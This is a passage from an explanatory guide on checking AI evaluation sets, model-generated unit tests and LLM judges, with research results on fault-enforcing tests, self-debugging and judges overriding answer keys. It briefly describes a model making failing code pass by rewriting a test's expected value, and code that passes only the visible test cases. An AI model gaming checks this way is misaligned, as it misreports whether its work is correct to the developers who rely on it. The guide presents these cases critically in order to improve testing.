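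In the example with 1,000 items, a person would have to read 230 disagreements to find 40 wrong keys, and would still miss the other ten wrong keys among the 770 agreements.

### Checking a sample by hand

Before using a generated test set, a tester can estimate its error rate as follows:

1. Keep the items out of use until the check is finished. In DeepEval, a tester can upload items as not finalised, and the software won't load them for testing until someone approves them.
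2. Pick about 200 items at random, with some from every topic and source document. For templates, read every formula as well, since one bad formula can spoil hundreds of items.
3. Have two people who know the subject answer each question from the source, without seeing the reference answer or any model's output.
4. Show them the reference answer. They then record whether the question is clear on its own, whether it has exactly one right answer, whether the source supports the reference answer, and whether the source is correct and up to date.
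5. Apply a rule, fixed in advance, for how many objections make an item faulty, and have a third person settle the disputes. Some subjects produce more disputes than others. Gema and colleagues' annotators agreed perfectly on which formal logic questions were faulty, but in virology their agreement was only 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
6. Calculate the error rate with its margin of uncertainty. Ten faulty items out of 200 is 5%, but the true rate for the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. With two faulty items, the range is 0.1% to 3.6%.

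Whether the set is good enough depends on how small a score gap the tester needs to measure. If the gap between two models is larger than the share of faulty items, the faults alone can't have caused it. A shop that finds two faults in its sample can still use the set to choose between chatbots that score 70% and 80%, since even a 3.6% error rate couldn't produce a ten-point gap. It can't rely on the set to choose between chatbots that score 94% and 95%, because faulty items could account for the one-point gap.

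If most of the faults come from one topic, document or template, the tester can repair or drop that part, then check a new sample. Scattered faults are harder to fix. In a set of 2,000 items with a 5% error rate, correcting the ten faults found in the sample would leave about 90 others, so the tester has to review every item or generate a new set from better sources.

Reference answers go out of date, so Langfuse suggests reviewing, each quarter, any items older than six months. It also suggests archiving obsolete items instead of deleting them, so that old scores still make sense.

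## Testing code with tests written by a model

Code is easier to grade than most text because a tester can run it. A test calls a function with some input and compares the result with an expected value, which serves as the reference answer. This requires no model judge, but someone still has to supply the expected value. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether a program behaved correctly, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. A unit test checks one small part of a program. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 105 papers, divides a unit test into a prefix that sets up a situation and an oracle that specifies what should then be true.

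A model can write both parts in seconds. It usually has the program in its context, and the easiest way to fill in the expected value is to work out what the program returns.

### A test that agrees with a bug

Suppose the shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, and a programmer writes this Python function:

```python
def can_return(days):
    return days < 30
```

The comparison should be `<=`. As written, the function turns away a customer who comes back on day 30. A model that sees only the code can work out that `can_return(30)` gives `False`, and write this test:

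```python
assert can_return(30) == False
```

The test passes. A model that works from the returns policy would write `assert can_return(30) == True`, which fails and exposes the bug.

The first test is circular, because its expected result came from the code under test. Older test generators such as EvoSuite also write tests this way. Like a chatbot's past outputs saved as reference answers, such a test is useful only as a regression test, to show when a later change alters the program's behaviour. When someone corrects the function, the test will fail, and a developer will have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

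### How often generated tests protect a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests (code changes that developers proposed and a project adopted) from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 broken copies, each with one small change, such as a different comparison sign or constant.

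They discarded the copies that the project's own tests caught, since the developers would presumably have noticed those faults before merging. They kept the rest only if a model that saw both the correct and the broken function could write a test, within eight attempts, that told them apart. This removed changes that don't affect what the program does.

For nearly all of the roughly 17,500 remaining copies, Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a regression test. It saw the code before the pull request and the broken code after it, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on both the broken and the correct code, then sorted the tests into four classes. The examples in the table refer to `can_return`.

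| Class | On the broken code | On the correct code | Example | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Expects a yes on day 30 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Expects a no on day 30 | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | Expects a yes on day 10 | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | Expects a yes on day 45 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

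Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 3.5 to one in every project. In one SciPy case, the injected fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings crashed. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error. The rates varied a lot between pull requests, and SciPy's true fault-enforcing rate could plausibly be from 8% to 26%. Still, 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one fault-enforcing test.

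#### Why accepting only passing tests causes this

Most tools that generate regression tests keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and repair or discard the rest. If the current code is faulty, this rule removes every fault-revealing test, because such a test by definition fails on faulty code. Only weak and fault-enforcing tests can remain. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed when the model ran out of turns. Under the usual rule, fault-enforcing tests would have made up 21% of the accepted tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

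The rule has a sensible purpose, since most failing tests are bad. Of the 5,389 generated tests that failed on the broken code, only 626 (12%) revealed the fault, and the other 88% also failed on the correct code. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible bug. On these figures, a developer would have to check about nine failing tests to find one that reveals a real fault. That may be worthwhile for a payment system, but most developers would soon stop reading the reports.

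#### What happens to the tests later

The researchers followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and its fault-enforcing test, through up to 49 later pull requests, putting the fault back into each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. In almost all the other cases, developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault.

This persistence is partly a result of the experiment's design, because nobody in the simulation read or corrected the tests, and a test's expected value doesn't change by itself. The results for tests written by the projects' own developers are more informative. Those tests later caught the same faults for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A bad generated test can therefore easily be the only test that checks the faulty behaviour.

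#### What injected faults cannot show

The study tested only code with known faults. Many real changes are correct, so the share of tests that enforce a fault should be lower in an ordinary project than the study's 8% to 17%. How much lower depends on how often the project merges bugs.

The faults were also artificial. Changing a comparison sign imitates a slip, but many real bugs come from misunderstanding what the program should do. The function's name, its comments and the code around it may then be consistent with the mistake, whereas a random change often conflicts with them. Charoosaei and colleagues report that many of the faults revealed by the tests were obvious and unrealistic. The researchers had also kept only faults that a model could detect when it saw both versions. For both reasons, models would probably reveal an even smaller share of real bugs.

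The study used a single small model. A stronger one might notice more faults, but it might also be better at producing the passing test that the instructions require. Because the researchers inserted the faults mechanically, the study can't show what happens when a model tests code containing its own mistakes.

### Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests

An earlier study found that models follow the code they are shown, even when it is faulty. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave models Java code and an assertion about it, and asked whether the assertion was correct. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions if the code was correct, but only 47% if it contained an injected fault. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, was much more accurate overall, but its acceptance rate fell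 further, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference.

The follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), used faults made by models. Five models wrote solutions to programming exercises, and the study kept the wrong ones, at most one per exercise for each model. Each model then wrote tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty solution, and 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

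Giving the model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone. When it saw the code, its tests still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description, even if it was asked to reason step by step or check its own tests, or if it wrote more of them. When shown the code and told to verify its work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, which caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the descriptions. The tests written from descriptions were often the least likely to trigger the faulty behaviour, so they probably did better because their expected values were right more often.

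Even so, they missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect. But a fresh conversation removes only the influence of the code. If the model misreads "within 30 days" the same way when it writes the solution and the test, the wrong solution will still pass.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had five models write oracles for ten real bugs in a Java library without seeing any source code. The models worked from plain-language requirements, which Ma and Eisty wrote for each bug based on the developers' fix. They then compared each oracle's answers with those of the actual program and those of a reference oracle they had built by hand from the fix.

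| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models matched the requirement more often than they matched the program. The differences are small, but none could have exceeded 4.2 points, because the reference oracle and the program gave the same answer in 95.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V3's gap of three points is most of that maximum. Ten bugs from one library are too few to show how well the method works in general. The requirements may also have been unusually helpful, since the people who wrote them already knew what had gone wrong.

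Hiding the code makes tests harder to write, because a model needs to know something about a program to write a test that runs. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, 2025) took tests that had exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions and asked older models to write new ones. They counted an assertion as accurate if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Accuracy was 41% when the models were given only the rest of the test, and 54% when they were also given the whole buggy class.

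Most of that gain came from an increase in the share of assertions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a working program, from 49% to 76%. Among those that compiled, accuracy was higher without the code, at roughly 83% against 70%, although the ones that compile may also be the easiest cases. A reasonable compromise is to give the model the function names, input and output types, and documentation, but not the body of the code.

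### When one model writes the solution and the tests

Programmers also use generated tests to improve a solution before anyone grades it. An early and influential method came from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*. A model writes many solutions to one problem, often 100, and then a large number of tests. The software runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

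score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

The software then picks a solution from the group with the highest score. In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two solutions pass the same three tests, for a score of 6. A third solution passes four tests, but no other solution passes the same four, so it scores only 4.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, this raised the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. The researchers measured success with the benchmark's own tests, so the result isn't circular. They also removed the example inputs and outputs from the problem descriptions so that the model couldn't copy real tests. If they had instead reported how many of the model's tests the chosen solution passed, they would have measured the model's agreement with itself.

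CodeT assumes that wrong solutions rarely agree with one another. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions for `can_return` reject a return on day 30 and 40 allow it. Of ten generated tests, eight cover other days, which all the solutions pass, and two wrongly expect a rejection on day 30. The wrong group scores 60 × 10 = 600 and the right group scores 40 × 8 = 320, so CodeT selects a wrong solution.

Researchers still use CodeT for comparison, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's agreement score to discard invalid tests. This should remove many bad tests, but when most solutions share a mistake, it could also discard the test that would have exposed that mistake.

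#### Debugging with self-generated tests

In self-debugging, a model writes a program, runs it on tests and revises it if any fail. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmark's tests with ten tests per problem that the model had written itself. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds of revision in which the model saw the details of each failure.

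| Model | First attempt | Revised with the benchmark's tests | Revised with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 84.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

All four models got worse when they relied on their own tests. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected values were correct, but only 59% of the problems had entirely correct expected values. Out of 100 programs, 92 would be right and eight would be wrong. If the bad tests were spread evenly, about 38 of the 92 correct programs would fail a bad test. Most failures would therefore be false alarms, and a model that changed its code to pass those tests would break working programs.

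A failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug when the first attempt is often wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it learned only whether its program had passed. The other three models still didn't improve. Results were generally better when the models ignored the expected values and traced their programs' intermediate values on the test inputs. This makes sense because more than 90% of the generated inputs were valid, while the expected values were less reliable.

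Newer models seem to depend less on such tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on models from late 2025 as they tried to fix 500 real issues in Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models may differ in other ways, the researchers also gave four models new instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing tests. No model's number of solved issues changed by more than 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

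One likely reason is that the agents used their test files mostly to see what the code was doing. The files contained more print statements than assertions, and printing a value to see what happens does not require an oracle.

Better tests might help more. *REAgent* (2026) counted a generated test as correct if it reproduced the reported bug and passed after the official fix. Only 13% of tests generated directly met this standard, compared with 23% to 46% when the system first worked out detailed requirements. Even these imperfect tests improved the final repairs. A wrong test does limited harm during repair if other tests decide whether the repair worked.

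### Checking the tests before trusting them

#### Write the tests first

The evidence favours writing tests from the specification before any code exists, or at least in a conversation that doesn't contain the code. Writing the tests first helps only if they then stay fixed. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests first, but when the code fails, it may revise the code, the tests or both. This is useful because generated tests are often wrong, but it also lets the model make failing code pass by changing a test from "day 30 is allowed" to "day 30 is refused". A safer rule would allow a change to an expected value only if someone can point to the sentence in the specification that requires it.

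#### Keep some tests hidden

A model that can read all the tests may write code that handles only those cases. If the visible tests cover days 10, 30 and 45, a function could pass by recognising those three numbers. This is much harder with hidden tests, which the model can't read and whose results it doesn't receive while it works. If a program passes 98% of the visible tests and 80% of comparable hidden ones, the developers should rely on the 80% figure. Hidden tests also need independent expected values, because a hidden test can still enforce a fault.

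#### Run the tests on correct and broken programs

A test set should pass on a program known to be correct. This check removes invalid and fault-enforcing tests, but a weak test would also pass it. To find out whether the tests can detect anything, the tester makes small deliberate changes to the correct program and counts how many of the broken versions fail at least one test. This is mutation testing. Each changed version is a mutant, a test that detects it "kills" it, and the result is the mutation score:

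mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

The correct version of `can_return` uses `days <= 30`. Suppose the test set expects a yes on day 10, a yes on day 30 and a no on day 45.

| Mutant | What goes wrong | Killed by |
|---|---|---|
| `days < 30` | Refuses day 30 | The day 30 test |
| `days >= 30` | Refuses early returns and accepts late ones | The day 10 and day 45 tests |
| `True` | Accepts everything | The day 45 test |
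| `days <= 31` | Accepts day 31 | No test |

The score is three out of four, or 75%. The surviving mutant shows that the tests need one that expects a no on day 31, which would raise the score to 100%. Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the correct program. If the number of days is always whole, `days < 31` is one of these, and the tester should leave it out of the count.

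Mutation testing is a much stricter check than coverage, which measures the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A single test on day 10 covers every line of `can_return` but kills only one of the four mutants. In the follow-up by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, average coverage was above 94% in nearly every condition, whether or not the tests caught many faults.

A high mutation score is meaningful only if the original program is correct. If a tester starts from the buggy version, `days < 30`, the correct version counts as a mutant, and the fault-enforcing test raises the score by killing it. The 2024 study of Java code illustrates the difference between sensitivity and correctness. Tests with model-written assertions killed 18% to 21% of mutants, about the same as or slightly more than tests with EvoSuite's assertions, but the same models' judgments of assertions shifted toward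 whatever the code did.

Developers of new software often have no correct program to start from. If the project has already fixed some bugs, they can run the tests on the versions from before and after each fix. For brand-new code, a person has to check the expected values against the specification, starting with boundary cases such as day 30 and any test that expects an error.

#### Report how many broken versions the tests catch

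A team that relies on generated tests should publish these results along with the pass rate. For example, it might report that 40 of 200 generated tests failed on the correct program and were removed. The other 160 caught 70 of 90 mutants and 6 of 15 real past bugs. The team should count real bugs separately because artificial ones are often easier to catch. A reader who learns that a new program passed all 160 tests would then know that the same tests had missed 9 of the 15 real bugs.

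## Grading free-text answers with and without a reference

A tester can run a program to see whether it works, but grading a chatbot's reply to a customer requires a grader that can recognise a right answer in wording nobody anticipated. Testers have five main methods for this, and each relies more on the grader's judgment than the one before.

### One reply, five grading methods

In the shop's test, the reference answer to "What if these shoes don't fit?" is "You're eligible for a 30 day refund at no extra cost." The chatbot correctly replies in different words: "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." A hypothetical second chatbot gives a wrong reply: "You're eligible for a 60 day refund at no extra cost." The table shows how each method would mark the two replies, assuming the model judge doesn't misread the text.

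| Method | What the grader has besides the reply | Correct reply | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reference answer | Fail | Fail |
| Word overlap | The reference answer | 73% | 91% |
| Model judge with a reference | The question and the reference answer | Pass | Fail |
| Model judge with a rubric | The question and a list of criteria | 4 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Model judge alone | The question | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

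Exact match works when the tester can ask for a short, fixed answer, such as the number of days and nothing else, but it marks nearly all free-text answers wrong.

Word overlap marks the wrong reply higher because it gives the number that matters no more weight than "a" or "at". All three sentences have 11 words, counting "30-day" as two, and the correct reply shares eight with the reference answer while the wrong one shares ten. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established metrics for translation and summarisation, also count short sequences of words but have the same weakness.

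The rubric in this example gives two points for stating the 30-day limit, one for offering a refund and one for saying that the refund costs nothing extra. The wrong reply misinforms the customer about the limit but still earns half the points, so the tester should make the correct limit a condition for earning any points.

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on memory for the time limit, so it may pass the wrong reply and fail the correct one.

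### How well graders use a correct reference

Some matching rules accept more than exact matches. Math-verify, for instance, is a program that recognises many equivalent ways of writing a number or formula. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with model judges on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect reply that people had labelled. Math-verify got 67% of the verdicts right, compared with 50% for guessing. It got 86% on numerical answers but only 52% on short text. GPT-4o, which also saw the reference answers, got 93%, and the freely downloadable Qwen3-32B got 96%.

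The same study has a harder set of 1,000 replies on which five strong judges had split three to two. Because 709 of those replies were wrong, a grader that rejected everything would have scored 71%. The rule-based math-verify and GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 76% and 73%, while the best judges reached 88%. Judges often erred by failing replies that listed the right values in a different order or gave a correct formula without simplifying it.

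Comparing an answer with a reference is a narrow enough task for a small model to learn. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains one on the verdicts of a larger judge that had seen the reference answers. Eleven people checked a sample of those verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. That agreement rate is little evidence of how well the larger judge would grade without the references.

### Why a metric without a reference is also a generator

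Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that grading without a reference amounts to using one text generator to evaluate another. A translation system has two parts. One is a function θ that gives a score to any output *y* for an input *x*, and the other is a search for the output with the highest score:

f(x) = the *y* that maximises θ(x, y)

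A reference-free metric M also takes an input and an output and returns a score. The same kind of search therefore works on the metric:

g(x) = the *y* that maximises M(x, y)

This makes g a translation system too, and by definition no other system can score higher on M. A reference-based metric takes a third input, the reference answer *y\**. A system under test doesn't have this answer, so it can't search for the output that maximises M(x, y, y\*).

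If the argument is right, developers can get the top score by searching better for what the metric rewards, without a better translation model. Systems that resemble g will tend to score well, and a system that translates better than g will lose marks wherever its improvements make it differ from g.

#### Translations and summaries

Deutsch and colleagues tested this on outputs from a 2019 translation competition, with 10 to 20 systems for each of 18 language pairs. One of their metrics, Prism-src, is itself a translation model. Its score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of a translation, so scores closer to zero are better. Searching for the highest-scoring output is therefore the same as translating with that model.

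In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but just has a terrible *Kater*, a word that means both "hangover" and "tomcat". Prism-src gave the human translation, which used "hangover", a score of −1.6, and its own output, which said that he "has only one powerful cat", a score of −0.4. In German to English, only one competing system scored lower than the human translations. Prism-src's own translations came first by its own measure in every language pair, but were only about average according to BLEURT, which compares translations with human references.

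For summaries, the researchers used QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and from the summary and checks how many of them the other text answers correctly. They built a summary for each news article by repeatedly adding the sentence that raised the QuestEval score most. These summaries got the highest QuestEval scores in both collections, but in one collection their ROUGE scores were among the lowest. Nearly all the summarisation models, 16 in one collection and 25 in the other, scored higher than the human-written summaries.

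The researchers couldn't afford to have people rate the new outputs, so their evidence of low quality comes from metrics that reward similarity to human references. They also assume that the human texts are better than the machines', which is likely but not certain for every summary. The "powerful cat" is wrong by any standard, though.

Deutsch and colleagues also treated each metric's highest-scoring output as a reference answer and graded all the systems against it. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src's own scores and 0.88 with QuestEval's. This fits the view that a reference-free metric in effect compares answers with a reference of its own. But two reasonable measures of quality will usually agree about which systems are good, so a high correlation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of Prism-src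 found no sign that similarity to the metric's own outputs had distorted its ranking of systems.

The formal argument also applies more widely than the paper's title suggests. A human grading without a reference also scores from the input and output alone, and would give top marks to the translation they like best. Reference-based grading has a similar limit, because the safest way to get full marks is to copy the reference, and a better translation may lose marks. Every grader therefore sets a ceiling on the quality it can reward. The important questions are how good that ceiling is and whether it depends on a model like the ones under test.

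#### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET-QE, the third metric in the study, is a test of how much outside information helps. Its developers trained it to predict people's ratings of translations, including some human translations. It had a weaker tendency than the other two metrics to score machine output above human text, probably because it learned something from the ratings that translation models don't learn.

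COMET-QE was still easy to exploit. Deutsch and colleagues had an existing system produce several candidate translations of each German sentence and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The chosen translations averaged 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry, but quality as measured by BLEURT did not improve comparably. Training a metric on human ratings reduces its bias toward similar systems, but the metric becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to choose outputs.

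The paper recommends using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems, not to decide which system is best. It makes a partial exception for qualities where a reference wouldn't help much, such as fluency or a summary's faithfulness to its article. Even there, it warns against treating the highest score as the goal.

#### When checking is easier than answering

The argument is much weaker for tasks where a checker can recognise a right answer that it couldn't easily find. Suppose the question is which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633. A program can check 89 × 97 in one step, with no stored answer. In the formal sense this checker is a generator, because someone could use it to search through every pair of numbers. But that search would find only correct answers, so a model can't get a high score by making the same mistake as the checker. Proof checkers for formal mathematics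 work the same way.

A model judge offers no such guarantee, even on questions with definite answers. Yan and colleagues had 12 models grade answers with references and then without them. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 79%, and ten other models lost between 6 and 19 points. The remaining model, a tiny one, did worse than guessing with or without references.

Qwen3-32B scored 79%, so it was doing some checking. That may be enough to catch blunders, but not to compare two strong chatbots. The researchers also tried reward models, which developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer. These models only had to pick the correct reply from each pair, and the best scored 78%.

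### Using the judge's own answer as the reference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to make model judges popular. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. GPT-4 and human experts with graduate-level education both compared pairs of replies from six chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first replies, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

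A judge can agree with others about which reply is better and still miss errors, as GPT-4 did when grading mathematics. Given wrong answers to ten problems, in both possible orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It failed even on elementary problems that it could solve by itself, because the replies misled it. Asking it to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake into its own working.

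The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the replies and put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference. Failures dropped to 3 in 20. They called this reference-guided grading, but the reference came from the judge itself. It kept GPT-4 from being distracted by the replies but gave it no new knowledge. GPT-4 was also one of the six chatbots under test, so in mathematics it could end up grading its own replies against its own solutions.

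MT-Bench's standard procedure uses stored references written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked these references in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. For one question, GPT-4 had to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that the area was zero and the triangle didn't exist.

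### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues (revised 2026) then tested how much a better reference helps. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 replies as correct, incorrect or unsure. A reply with any mistake counted as incorrect.

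The annotators for *No Free Labels* often disagreed. In the published labels, one annotator marked a GPT-4o reply about pension plans as correct, while the other two were unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of replies without a clear majority verdict, so their results cover the replies that were easier to judge.

Five of the models then served as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's. The study measures agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa:

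kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with the annotators on 80% of replies and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table shows GPT-4o's results as a judge, split by whether it had answered the question correctly itself. In pairwise grading, the judge had to pick the correct reply out of two. In single grading, it marked one reply at a time.

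| Reference given to GPT-4o | Pairwise, question it got right | Pairwise, question it got wrong | Single, question it got right | Single, question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o couldn't answer a question, its grades without a reference were not much better than chance, and using its own answer as the reference seems to have made them slightly worse. It graded answers to those questions well when it had the expert's answer. The other four judges showed the same general pattern.

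These models are old, and a current judge could answer many more of the questions. But testers usually want the hardest questions models can attempt, which are also the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

#### A weaker judge with a better key

In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when it had the experts' answers. GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers and 0.47 with none. A tester with a limited budget may therefore get more from paying for reference answers than for a stronger judge. The advantage disappeared in pairwise grading, where Qwen reached an F1 score of 0.85 with the experts' answers and GPT-4o reached 0.86 with its own. Picking the better of two replies is easier than grading one alone, particularly if one is obviously bad.

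Simpler methods did worse than either. In pairwise grading, the best word-overlap metric had a kappa of 0.28 and BLEU had 0.15, even though they used the experts' answers. The best reward model, which used no reference, had a kappa of 0.44, lower than every judge with an expert reference.

The experts' answers helped mainly because they were correct. For the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared several kinds of reference, combining the results from all five judges:

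| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, and marked correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error around the first two figures overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. A subtly wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one, because the judges used it to fail correct replies.

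The study's design probably makes the expert references look more useful than they are. The annotators were given the same references and told to grade as if they were correct, so a judge using those references would agree with the annotators even where a reference was wrong. The analysts had checked their solutions carefully, but one published solution still uses a property value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000. That hardly affects the answer, but if a larger mistake of this kind had led the judge and the annotators to the same wrong grade, it would have counted as agreement.

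### When the judge disregards the answer key

The case for references assumes that the judge will follow them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. They used four sets of factual questions and 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. A random swap used another answer of the same general type, so if the answer to a question about goalkeepers was Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer suggested by GPT-5, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

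Each question had two replies, one matching the original reference and the other matching the swapped reference. The judge was given one of the references and had to say whether a reply agreed with it, even if that reference was wrong. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct by this standard on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | After a random swap | Original reference | After a plausible swap |
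|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

After a swap, a judge that rejected both replies would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and went by the facts would score close to zero. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, and Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on replies that matched the swapped reference. Together, these results suggest that GPT-4o mostly rejected both replies, one because it contradicted the reference and the other because it was false. Llama must also have accepted some replies that contradicted the reference.

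The judges could follow the instructions when the reference matched their own answer. In another version of the test, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and made its wrong answer the new reference, and accuracy hardly changed. When the reference did conflict with the judge's answer, accuracy dropped more if the swapped-in name was famous, and less for facts that change quickly, about which a model has less fixed knowledge.

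Changing the prompt helped only a little. On SciQ with random swaps, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, although the same request helped with plausible swaps. Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the other models in the table, so training a model to reason may help more than prompting an older model to reason step by step. This may not hold for every judge, but testers can check their own by swapping a few dozen references.

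Random swaps are also an extreme test, because real answer keys seldom contain errors as obvious as listing a non-footballer as a great goalkeeper. The plausible swaps are closer to the errors in real keys, and GPT-4o still lost 22 points on them.

### How overriding changes the answer key

A judge that overrides the reference replaces part of the answer key with its own answers. If the judge is also the tested model, the test becomes circular again on those items, even though an expert wrote the key and the tester stored it properly. If the judge is a different but related model, the test is less circular, but the judge will still tend to pass mistakes that both models make.

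A simple formula shows when this makes the key worse. Let K be the share of reference answers that are right, J the share of questions the judge would answer correctly, and *o* the share of disagreements in which the judge overrides the reference. If overriding is equally likely whichever of them is right, then:

accuracy of the key in effect = K + o × (J − K)

Suppose 95% of the shop's reference answers are right, and a judge without the policy would get 80% of the questions right. If the judge overrides the reference in 30% of disagreements, the answers it grades against are only 90.5% accurate. At the same override rate, a judge that could answer 98% of the questions would raise that accuracy to 95.9%.

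Overriding the reference can therefore help when the reference is poor and the judge is strong. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference in which they had deliberately swapped the definitions of two retirement products, annuities and individual retirement accounts. They told GPT-4o in the prompt that the reference was always correct, but it pointed out the mistake and passed a reply with the correct definitions.

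Real judges don't override the reference at random, so the formula is only a guide. They seem to do it most on stable, well-known facts, where they are more likely to be right. That could make overriding useful for a general-knowledge test with a carelessly written answer key, but not for questions about a shop's returns policy, which the judge can learn only from the reference or the policy itself.

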